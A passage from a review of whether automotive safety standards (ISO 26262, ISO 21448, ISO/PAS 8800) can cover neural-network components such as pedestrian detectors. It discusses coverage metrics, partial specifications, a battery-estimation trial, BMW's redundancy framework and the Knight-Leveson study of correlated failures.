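Finally, engineers trace each part of the software back to a requirement, a safety goal and a hazard. This catches unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for. For the detector, engineers can trace the hazard to the requirement "identify pedestrians" and perhaps to the training images, but no individual parameter corresponds to a particular requirement. *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications* (Henriksson, 2020) argues that this problem is serious enough to keep deep networks out of safety-critical applications for now.

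### How many techniques carry over

Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6 of the 2011 edition, 34 for individual units and the rest for the architecture. They rated each of the 34 "OK" if engineers could use it on a network unchanged, "Adapt" if it needed some modification, as a walk-through does, and "N/A" if it was fundamentally about code, like the rule on variable names. Techniques that ignore the inside of the unit, such as testing values at the boundary of the permitted range, were mostly "OK".

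Salay and colleagues rated about 40 per cent of the techniques N/A, and the share was similar among those that the standard recommends or highly recommends. They rated many of the highly recommended techniques OK, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

The 40 per cent figure is less serious than it sounds. Ten of the 34 techniques are the design principles for source code, and Salay and Czarnecki later judged all ten inapplicable, so they probably make up most of the N/A group. A network has no variable names to mix up, for example, so it loses nothing if a rule against mixing them up does not apply. Salay and colleagues also observe that Part 6 fits badly with functional and logic programming, two established ways of writing ordinary software. They recommend that the standard state the purpose of each technique, such as making the software clearer, without prescribing how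 to achieve it.

The 2018 sequel estimates how much verification and testing would remain usable if engineers lacked either a specification or an implementation that people can interpret. It covers 83 methods, eight more than the first count, which apparently left out the coding guidelines. Each method has a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if the standard highly recommends it. The score is the total weight of the usable methods divided by the total weight of all methods, averaged over the four ASILs.

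| What the engineers have | Verification still usable | Testing still usable |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretable implementation but no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification but no interpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |

When people can't interpret the implementation, engineers can still do nearly all of the prescribed testing but only about a quarter of the verification. A pedestrian detector that uses a neural network lacks both an interpretable implementation and a complete specification, aLcombination that Salay and Czarnecki did not score. Lacking both cannot leave more methods usable than lacking one, so at most 26 per cent of verification and 52 per cent of testing would remain. The scores measure how much of the prescribed work engineers can do, not how many dangerous errors each method would have caught.

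Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, looked for what Part 6 lacks. As Henriksson later summarised the study, most of the 34 methods exist to make a unit easier to interpret, and two interviews pointed to three areas that need standard methods of their own:

- **Training.** Engineers need ways to ensure that what the network learns matches the function they designed.
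- **Sensitivity.** They need to check that small changes to a known input do not upset the output.
- **Test design.** Test cases have to be more varied, because developers often train and test on similar data and become too confident.

Two interviews are very little evidence about the industry, and Borg also led the workshop study, so the two studies are not independent. But anyone can check Part 6 for the three areas, so they do not depend on the interviewees' authority. They also show a limit of counting applicable techniques, because every technique in the standard could apply to a network and the standard could still omit the step that determines the network's behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki reached a similar view and drafted twelve new requirements, most of them about collecting data, choosing a type of model, training it and dividing the data for testing.

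The "Adapt" group is the hardest to interpret because a technique belongs there if somebody can describe a version for neural networks, whether or not that version serves the original's purpose. Researchers have since tested one such adaptation, of structural coverage, fairly thoroughly.

### Structural coverage and neuron coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose a brake controller uses the previous radar reading when the current one is missing. If an engineer tests it only with complete radar data, the coverage report will show that the instructions for a missing reading never ran. The engineer can then read those instructions, write a test for them, and perhaps discover that the "previous" reading may be a minute old.

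Part 6 lists three measures of this kind. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that ran. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes, such as "missing" and "not missing", that occurred. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough for the decision to brake: the car brakes for a near pedestrian, but not for a distant pedestrian or for a near object that is not a pedestrian.

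A typical neuron in a network multiplies each input by a parameter, adds the results, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The program repeats these few instructions for every neuron, so one photograph of an empty road can execute every line. Statement coverage then reaches 100 per cent before the network has processed an image of a pedestrian. Branch coverage is hardly better, because the only decision is whether a sum is negative, and among thousands of neurons the first image will almost certainly produce both outcomes.

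In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed replacing line coverage with neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Unlike line coverage, it varies a good deal between networks and between sets of tests. On a standard set of 10,000 handwritten-digit images, it was 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent for three networks.

It is unclear what an engineer should do about the missing 42 per cent in the first of these. Someone can read the instructions in an untested branch of the brake controller, but a neuron that never became active might respond to something dangerous that the test images lack, or to nothing that matters.

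Other researchers devised finer measures. One measure divides the range of outputs each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares six measures, including a version of MC/DC.

For a safety case, the important question is whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports an experiment, on several networks and datasets, that measured the rank correlation between the coverage of subsets of test inputs and the number of faults each subset revealed. One coverage measure, which compares the network's internal activity on test inputs with its activity on training inputs, had no significant correlation with faults in any network or dataset. Other measures had some significant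 correlations, but the paper concludes that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection". *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states a similar result in its title.

Coverage may still help testers think of new inputs. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), test generators that try to raise coverage uncover defects less effectively than generators that use the network's gradients, which show how to change an image to make an error more likely. But retraining a network on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so the two methods seem to expose different weaknesses.

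In ordinary code, each coverage gap shows an engineer a decision that nobody has tested, although high coverage does not prove that the code is correct. Neuron coverage gives a percentage but does not identify untested decisions in this way. Part 6 allows a company with insufficient coverage to give a rationale instead of adding tests. A company could therefore comply by explaining why the measure is meaningless for its network, but the assessor would then have an argument instead of the measurement the standard normally provides.

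### Writing a requirement for "pedestrian"

The specification problem is more basic, because most of Part 6 is about checking software against its requirements. A requirement applies to every input of a certain kind, including inputs that nobody has recorded, whereas a set of training images shows the right answer only for those images. A network's agreement with its training images is also poor evidence that it is correct, because the training algorithm adjusts the network until it agrees.

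Salay and Czarnecki answer that engineers can often write a partial specification. They treat the detector as a function that gives an output for each image. A partial specification may permit several outputs for a valid image, whereas a complete one permits exactly one. The partial specification can include a necessary condition, such as the limit on a pedestrian's height, or a sufficient one, such as the rule that a standing object with a properly connected head, torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian.

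It can also include invariants, which are changes to the image that should leave the answer the same. If g moves an image one pixel to the right, then F(g(I)) should equal F(I) for every image I. Adding snow to the scene should not change the answer either. Invariants are useful because developers can state them without defining a pedestrian. Developers can also use them to generate more training images, and testers can check them on unlabelled images.

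The rules about the pedestrian's body are weaker than they look. A shop mannequin satisfies the "sufficient" condition, and Salay and Czarnecki suggest a separate rule about shop windows to deal with them. They also acknowledge what they call a grounding problem. To apply the rule to an image, a program has to find the legs and the head, which people can't fully define in pixels any more than they can define a pedestrian. A kinematic outline of the body avoids some of this problem, but developers still have to train part of the outline from examples.

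Sometimes engineers can replace the requirement with a stricter one they can specify. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" needs no definition of a person, and ordinary code with radar or lidar (a laser scanner) could meet it. Salay and Czarnecki would require ordinary programming wherever the stricter requirement is acceptable. An emergency brake that reacted to every obstacle would miss fewer pedestrians, but it would also brake for cardboard boxes, so SMIRK needs its network.

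Where engineers cannot specify behavior with rules, Salay and Czarnecki want them to write requirements for the data. Using a method borrowed from software testing, engineers would divide the possible inputs into classes, such as seated people at dusk, and include examples from every combination, with more from the dangerous ones. In ordinary code, one test can represent a whole class because similar inputs usually go through the same branch. One test of a neural network may not represent its class, because the network's errors can depend on details such as the background. The method can usefully show that a dataset has no obvious gaps, but including examples from a class provides little evidence of how the network will handle other inputs in that class.

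Defenders of the standard can also reply that requirements for conventional software are incomplete. The Volpe Center reported that most software-related accidents stem from flawed requirements, and those accidents presumably involved conventional code. The standard is also less rigid than its critics imply, because, as Borg and colleagues point out, it already exempts model-based development from some of its provisions.

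This reply refutes the claim that an incomplete specification rules out a safe product, but the two kinds of software still differ. If the requirements for a brake controller omit a case, an engineer can read the code to find out what the car will do, whereas with a network the engineer can only try examples. Incomplete requirements are common and manageable, but they are much harder to manage when nobody can interpret the implementation.

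### The objections since 2018

Later assessments repeat much of this criticism. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) examines five weaknesses of neural networks that process road images. A network may generalise poorly to new conditions, need too much computing power, be hard to explain, produce implausible results such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, or fail when someone slightly manipulates the image. The paper finds that ISO 26262 never mentions neural networks and covers none of the five weaknesses.

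They nevertheless use the standard's hazard analysis (HARA, in Part 3) to rate all five. It works well when a weakness directly affects what the car does, as when poor generalisation leads to a missed object and a fatal collision. It works less well for the lack of explanation, which they list as a hazard but also call "not directly hazardous". Their exercise supports a narrower version of the critics' case, in which the hazard analysis mostly carries over and the problems are in the standard's software part.

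Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) make a broader criticism in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. After surveying research, standards and regulation, they conclude that current methods cannot deal with the challenges of AI systems, and that car standards pay much less attention to data than general AI standards do. They also raise a problem with reuse. Part 6 relies on engineers verifying a unit before building on it, but developers often take a network already trained on general images and train it further for their own task. This changes the parameters, so evidence about the original network no longer holds.

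The survey, published in November 2024, lists ISO/PAS 8800 as still under development, so its criticism about data does not cover the document that deals most directly with AI in cars. The "data-driven" assurance it proposes is also vague, and Ullrich and colleagues leave the details to future research.

Of the objections from 2017 and 2018, the one about hazards is now much weaker. Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to recognise hazards that arise without a malfunction, and ISO 21448 now covers many of them. The objection to code-oriented design rules is still correct but matters little. The objections to code review and structural coverage remain serious, because people still can't read a large network the way they read code and the proposed coverage measures predict faults poorly. Partial specifications and data requirements have reduced the specification problem without solving it.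 In 2023 an engineer still complained to Heyn and colleagues about the lack of an acceptable error rate for software.

The objection that ISO 26262 does not fit "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, has become more pressing. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging such designs, and assumed in their count that networks would be single units in a conventional architecture. Ullrich and colleagues report that developers are exploring end-to-end designs for the whole driving task, and argue that their better performance contributes to safety. An end-to-end network has no separate pedestrian detector for which engineers could write a requirement or design a unit test. It also removes most of the architectural design, the step of Part 6 that carries over best.

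## The case that the standards hold and need only extending

ISO 26262 has twelve parts, and the criticism of its code reviews and coverage measures concerns only Part 6. Someone who accepts all of that criticism could keep the other eleven parts and write a different Part 6 for neural networks. ISO takes roughly this view. Since 2022 it has published two documents that supplement ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence.

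### What a network leaves unchanged

Under ISO 26262, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) for ghost braking does not depend on how the car computed the command to brake. A lorry driver behind the car has the same second or two to respond whether a programmer made a mistake or a neural network mistook a shadow for a person. This is why Pavlitska and colleagues could apply the standard's hazard analysis to neural networks.

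Most of the car is conventional too. A production car with SMIRK's design would still have brakes, wiring, a radar, a power supply and a controller written in ordinary code. These parts wear out or contain bugs as they always have, and FMEA, fault trees and code review are as effective on them as before.

The standards work particularly well while a driver supervises the car. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. They criticise the use of existing standards for such systems, but not for simpler ones like lane keeping. A violent steering movement could take the car out of its lane before the driver can react, which calls for ASIL D. Ordinary code can prevent this by capping the steering force, without any information about the road. The driver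 can usually correct a gentle drift that stays under the cap, so its rating falls to QM. ISO 26262 then requires nothing more, and the software that finds the lane does not need a high ASIL. Engineers use ISO 21448 to set an acceptable rate of drifting, for example one failure in 1,000 hours, and show by test drives that the car achieves it.

Pedestrian braking is harder to divide like this. The system has to brake fully when someone steps into the road, so a cap on braking force would also weaken its response to real people.

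Defenders of the standards can also point to precedent. ISO 26262 began as an adaptation of IEC 61508, and its second edition added semiconductors and motorcycles. UL Solutions' *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a post by a certification company, describes plans to tailor Part 6 to machine learning in the third edition. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because chip designers work from a specification and can trace a fault to a place in the circuit, while engineers can do neither with a machine-learning component.

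The existing standards are enough for some AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report for all industries known as TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I under the existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods to fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The class depends largely on whether people understand what the component models. If a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the output, engineers can check the trained model against it. A formula fitted to the temperature of an electric motor would probably belong in Class I. No such relationship connects pixels to the label "pedestrian", so the detector in SMIRK belongs in Class II at best.

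### Four groups of scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 26262 starts from the description of a function and covers only departures from it. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If nobody specified that an automated car should slow down on a bad surface, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the analysis produces no requirement about potholes.

ISO 21448 covers such gaps in the description, as well as performance limits, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian. Engineers call the circumstance that exposes the weakness a triggering condition. Here it could be glare from low sun, or a dark coat in front of a hedge.

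The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car brakes for an adult crossing in daylight, as tests confirm | The car misses people in dark coats at dusk, and the developers have seen it happen |
| **Unknown** | The car would brake for a unicyclist, but nobody has tried | The car would miss someone carrying a mattress, and nobody has noticed |

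Developers shrink the group of known hazardous scenarios by changing the product. They can add training images, fit a second sensor or narrow the operational design domain, for example by switching the function off in the dark. Once the scenario with people in dark coats no longer poses an unreasonable risk, it moves to the group of known harmless scenarios.

To shrink the unknown hazardous group, developers analyse the weaknesses of each sensor, vary scenes in simulation, drive long distances and, after release, study reports from the road. If a test driver meets the man with the mattress, the scenario moves from unknown to known. It is still hazardous, but the developers can now work on it.

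Some hazardous scenarios always remain unknown, and nobody can count them. The company therefore has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, based partly on how rarely new hazardous scenarios turn up. Developers also have to retest a neural network on the known scenarios after each retraining, because its behaviour may have changed.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 is a standard for finding and reducing insufficiencies, but it has no framework for the life cycle of an AI component, including the quality of its data, as Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld point out in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026). ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplies one. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

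ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles except mopeds. It covers systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies", which are wrong outputs from a network that works as built but isn't good enough. In one respect its scope is broader than that of ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on the car's awareness of its surroundings. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning in general and doesn't give details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

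According to Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, ISO 26262 still governs the vehicle function as a whole, all its conventional parts, and even ordinary code inside the AI system, such as a program that resizes camera images before they reach the network. The new specification covers only the AI system as a unit and the trained model within it.

### One requirement from the hazard to the road

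SMIRK predates ISO/PAS 8800, but its pedestrian-detection requirement can illustrate how the specification would work. The first steps would not change, because ISO places hazard analysis outside the specification's scope. Engineers would rate the missed pedestrian under ISO 26262, arrive at ASIL B if they assume an attentive driver, and write a safety goal. They would then derive the requirement "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" from that goal and assign it to the AI system.

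No network can meet that requirement without exception, so engineers would then refine it by describing the inputs it covers, such as distances, light, weather and postures, and by choosing a measure of error and setting a limit on it. SMIRK's requirements already take this form, with a 7 per cent limit on missed pedestrians. The committee added an annex on common performance measures and another on how to identify software units within a neural network. Participants in the workshops by Borg and colleagues had asked about both without getting an answer.

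A problem found during development can also change the requirement. Suppose the developers cannot find enough images of people at night, or the network keeps missing them. In the life cycle that Skoglund and colleagues describe, the developers report the problem to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who may restrict the function to daylight or add a different kind of sensor. The team then revises the requirement and repeats the work.

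About fifteen pages of ISO/PAS 8800 cover data. Developers first analyse how a flaw in the dataset could lead to a dangerous output. They might notice that hardly any images show people half hidden by parked vans. They then write requirements for the data, design the dataset, collect and label the images, check the result, and maintain the dataset afterwards. Engineers interviewed by Heyn and colleagues had complained that nobody told them how varied their data should be, and this procedure at least makes somebody responsible for deciding. It probably doesn't specify how many images should be dark. The committee writes in the introduction that AI has too many applications, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product.

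Engineers then test the network alone, the AI system around it and finally the car. According to Skoglund and colleagues, they analyse each dangerous miss by estimating the risk, looking for the cause in the requirements, the dataset or the model, and choosing a countermeasure. They can reuse FMEA and fault trees, among other techniques. If most of the missed people wore dark coats, the dataset may contain too few images of people dressed that way. An isolated miss may have no cause that anyone can find, and then the engineers can only judge whether such misses are rare enough. This departs from Part 6, which, in Salay and Czarnecki's reading, treats every failed test as serious.

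All this evidence goes into an assurance argument, which combines numerical targets with reasoning about why the tests are believable. Each project builds its own argument, an approach that the standard UL 4600 takes for automated vehicles as a whole. After the car is sold, the company collects data from the road, reviews the argument periodically, and retrains, revalidates and reapproves the network when the new data make it necessary. For example, if electric scooters became common in a city after the car's release, the company might need to add their riders to the next training set.

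ISO/PAS 8800 includes, in outline, much of what the critics asked for. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki drafted requirements on collecting data, choosing a type of model and training it, and the specification covers all three. Few companies seem to have adopted it formally so far. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld held twelve interviews with practitioners and researchers for their master's thesis, and found that some individuals knew the specification but companies largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it. Twelve interviews can't establish how common this is, and the specification was then about eighteen months old.

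### A trial on a battery

Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a simpler component than a pedestrian detector, one that estimates how full an electric car's battery is (its "state of charge"). The battery's control software relies on this estimate to stop charging in time. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

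Conventional software estimates the charge by adding up the current that flows in and out and applying known relations between voltage and charge. The network in the study, which other researchers had trained, takes 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature and outputs the charge as a percentage.

The team placed a simple conventional monitor next to the network. The monitor uses voltage and temperature to block an estimate that could lead to the most dangerous outcome, a runaway rise in temperature. The team applied ISO 26262 to the monitor and ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. They then took the standard list of ways a sensor can fail, such as a constant offset or a signal stuck at one value, and assigned the countermeasures to the monitor or the network. Some of the responsibility stayed with the network because the monitor cannot catch every kind of error.

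In the experiment, the team deliberately damaged the network's inputs. A computer stores each reading as 64 bits, some of which set the number's scale while others hold its digits. The team forced one bit at a time to 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery, covering 62 bits in each of the three inputs, and compared the network's estimates with those for undamaged readings.

Damage to the scale bits caused large errors, while damage to the digits mattered less the closer they were to the end of the number. Errors in voltage affected the estimate most, followed by current and then temperature. Forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the other two inputs, yet the distorted temperature readings affected the estimates least. The network evidently gives temperature little weight, which nobody could have learned from the readings alone.

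Some of the faults would be easy to catch. The software converts every reading to a scale from 0 to 1. With the eleventh bit stuck at 1, a voltage of 0.4 on this scale becomes 1.6, which a range check would reject. But with the same bit stuck at 0, 0.8 becomes 0.2, an ordinary value. The monitor would need an independent reading for comparison to detect that fault.

The study shows that engineers can divide a real function between the two standards and find a testable requirement on each side, but it provides much less evidence that the result is safe. The team left evaluation of the monitor for later work. They trained the network on data from six discharge cycles, although the hazard arises during charging, and tested it at room temperature. They did not test the same faults on a conventional estimator, which would presumably also give wrong results if its voltage reading were wrong. Most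 importantly, the experiment tested a stuck bit, which is a classical hardware fault. It did not test whether poor training data cause the network to err on correct readings, which is the main problem ISO/PAS 8800 exists to address.

Cameras are also a much harder case than batteries. A battery has three inputs and well-understood physics, so a few lines of code can recognise a dangerous voltage. Nobody can write an equally simple check for whether an image contains a pedestrian. If they could, the car would not need the network. Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference when they note that functions with complex sensors need ISO 21448 as well.

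### No route to an ASIL

Engineers at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, object in *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how an AI system achieves an ASIL. A team whose pedestrian detector has to meet ASIL B can look up the recommended techniques for ordinary code in Part 6 of ISO 26262, but has no corresponding list for the neural network.

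Two of the engineers, Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke, propose to fill the gap by adding three phases to development, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. Each phase must produce certain properties, such as robustness. Borrowing from IEC 61508, they give every test method a value for its rigour, and the more effective the tests, the higher the ASIL the component achieves.

Supporters of extending the standards can cite this proposal. If two engineers can derive a route to an ASIL from IEC 61508, the existing framework can accommodate one, and a later edition could adopt it. The ASIL of ordinary software doesn't correspond to a measured failure rate either, so it may be unfair to require one for a network.

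The comparison with ordinary software is weaker than it looks, because engineers have decades of experience with code review and unit tests, and some grounds to believe that more rigorous work leaves fewer bugs. For neural networks, they would first have to find out which tests are effective. Experiments showed that neuron coverage, which had looked like a rigorous measure, predicts faults poorly. Volkswagen developers who use the rating scheme report that it helped them find "white spots" in their data and reduced the need for late testing in the vehicle. These results are useful, but they don't show that a detector with a higher rating misses fewer people.

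### Who sets the target for the network?

Werling and colleagues ask, in effect, how engineers would set a limit like SMIRK's 7 per cent for a car without an attentive driver, even if that figure were right for a supervised one. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for each component, including the AI. ISO 21448 suggests doing this for systems at Level 3 and above, where the driver need not watch the road, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how. It merely mentions the statistical methods they consider essential, such as simulating large numbers of random traffic situations.

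They see a related problem in ISO 26262, which expects developers to resolve every error they identify. Their example is a requirement to locate pedestrians within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre. Intensive testing will always find violations. While a driver supervises, a simple safeguard and the driver's reactions compensate for them. At Level 3, safety depends much more on the perception software, so developers can no longer put off deciding how many violations are acceptable.

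BMW responded by calculating the risk from the bottom up. Engineers listed hazardous situations, designed the system with redundant sensors, measured how often each part failed and combined the results in a simulation of the whole car. In a simplified example, three kinds of sensor vote on whether to brake, which cuts the necessary test data a hundredfold. This reduction depends on the sensors failing independently, and they might well not in fog or heavy rain.

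Werling and colleagues fit their framework into the V-model, build on ISO/PAS 8800 and describe the result as fulfilling the existing standards. BMW also obtained regulatory approval for the car, which drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. This supports the case for continuity. But Werling and colleagues also write that the existing standards alone cannot validate a system at Level 3 or above, and their safety argument rests mainly on the methods they added. A company can therefore follow all three standards and still have to devise its own calculation to show that its car is safe enough. The evidence for the framework comes from one product in a narrow setting, described by people who helped build it, with numbers simplified for the reader.

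### Where the revisions stand

In January 2024, UL Solutions and Ward expected the third edition of ISO 26262 in 2027, but Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from a training company, now puts publication in the second quarter of 2028, after a second working draft in late 2026 and a draft for formal vote in late 2027. ISO closed comments on the working draft of one part in March 2026. Part 6 attracted the most comments, about 300, and Omnex lists the validation of machine learning first among the gaps the committees still have to close.

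The new edition will probably stay narrow in scope. The working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* still covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a working system does its job. A detector that misses people without any fault would therefore still fall under the companion standards. Omnex expects the revised ISO 21448 to reach its formal vote only at the end of 2028.

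ISO/PAS 8800 is also under revision. In an interview with Hengl, *Safety as a commitment to people*, Moritz Schneider of BMW, who chairs the working group for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, calls the further development of ISO/PAS 8800 the next major step for automated driving. In March 2026 ISO dropped a plan for a second specification of the same type (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*), and on 7 October it registered two parts of a full international standard instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2026) will define the terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (ISO, 2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. A paper for the United Nations group on AI in vehicles, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI-Enabled Road Vehicles*, dates the new standard to 2029.

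ISO's working group on safety and artificial intelligence started two technical reports in June 2026 that bear on the objections. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) announces a report with worked applications, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) announces one on evaluation. For industry in general, the technical specification TS 22440 will succeed TR 5469. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples of application, and comments on the committee draft closed in April 2026.

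China Radio International's *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (September 2026) reported that China's standards administration had approved the start of work on an international standard on AI safety in cars. Chinese and US experts lead the project jointly, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that automated driving may fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours, and that the project has to divide this figure among the AI subsystems in different scenarios, which is the breakdown Werling and colleagues found missing.

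The limit is hard to interpret without a definition of failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, could fail once a day and still comply. That is strict if a failure means needless hesitation, but far too lax if it means missing a pedestrian. ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one per 100 million hours for random hardware failures that violate an ASIL D safety goal. It is unclear how the project relates to the two new ISO parts on AI safety, because the Chinese report gives no ISO number for the project and ISO's entries for those parts contain no failure rate.

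Aviation regulators have also chosen to extend their existing standards. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine-learning systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. The guidance keeps the established standards for conventional software and hardware and adds "learning assurance", in which developers set requirements for data, manage the training and verify the trained model before installing it. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach into formal rules and guidance. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to give manufacturers an accepted way to obtain approval for machine-learning components. EASA's 2024 guidance does not cover models that continue to learn after they enter service.

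## The case for surrounding learned components with conventional safeguards

ISO/PAS 8800 requires evidence about the network itself. According to an older idea in safety engineering, the network doesn't have to meet ISO 26262 if a conventional component that does meet it can keep the car safe whatever the network outputs. Evidence about the network would then be less important, and a company could use even a network for which TR 5469 lists no sufficient set of methods.

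### Propose, check, fall back

The network proposes an action, such as continuing at 50 km/h. A simpler checker tests the proposal against fixed limits, for instance whether the gap ahead is long enough for the car to stop. If the proposal passes, the car carries it out; otherwise a fallback takes over, perhaps a basic controller that can only brake in its lane. This design assigns the safety requirement to the checker and the fallback, leaving the network to make the ride smooth and efficient. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, 2023) describes several designs of this type, including the Simplex architecture, which Sha introduced.

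BMW's traffic-jam system has a similar structure. As Werling and colleagues describe it, a "comfort channel" that combines all the sensors normally drives the car. Separate camera, radar and lidar channels each check that the car keeps a safe distance for its speed. If at least two find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path. The voting software is simple enough for static analysis and full branch coverage, the Part 6 techniques that accomplish little on a neural network. But the three channels that supply the votes are neural networks, so only part of this safeguard is conventional.

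### Sharing an ASIL between channels

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict safety requirement between redundant elements, a method called ASIL decomposition. Two elements developed to ASIL B can together fulfil an ASIL D requirement. Engineers can also assign ASIL D to one element and QM to the other, which suits a design that pairs a checker developed to ASIL D with a neural network that has no ASIL rating.

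The standard's two conditions are that the elements are sufficiently independent and that each complies with the original requirement by itself. Two separate steering limiters can satisfy both, because either one alone keeps the force under the cap, but two pedestrian detectors can't, because each sometimes misses somebody. Werling and colleagues conclude that each of BMW's sensor channels must keep its original ASIL despite the redundancy. They suggest that a revised standard could accept a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits combine.

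### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

If a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that defeats both, such as thick fog, those misses always coincide and contribute 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 to the joint miss rate. The rest coincide only by chance, which adds 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million. The joint rate is therefore about one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent detectors. In general, if each detector has a miss rate *p* and a fraction *β* of its misses are shared, the joint rate is *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)². The first term dominates when *p* is much smaller than *β*, so halving both miss rates roughly halves the joint rate, whereas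 it would quarter the rate if the misses were independent.

If the car brakes only when both detectors report a pedestrian, it has fewer false alarms, but the detectors' misses add up to nearly two in 1,000. BMW's two-out-of-three vote is a compromise, since one sensor's error can neither trigger braking nor prevent it. In a simplified example from Werling and colleagues, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. If their errors are independent, the vote fails about once in 90,000 encounters. A shared cause that blinded two sensors once in 10,000 encounters would make failures ten times as frequent, but it would most likely not appear in a sample of 1,000 encounters.

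Even different kinds of sensor can fail for the same reason. Radar and lidar software, for example, can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. The condition that causes a failure can also weaken the fallback meant to handle it. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.

### Tests of independence

Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, so that a majority vote would mask each program's bugs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program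 ran on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles as if this were the same as comparing the angles, but the two comparisons can give different results in borderline cases because numerical precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

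Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and they cautioned that other applications might behave differently. Supporters of the technique criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the reliability life-critical software needs.

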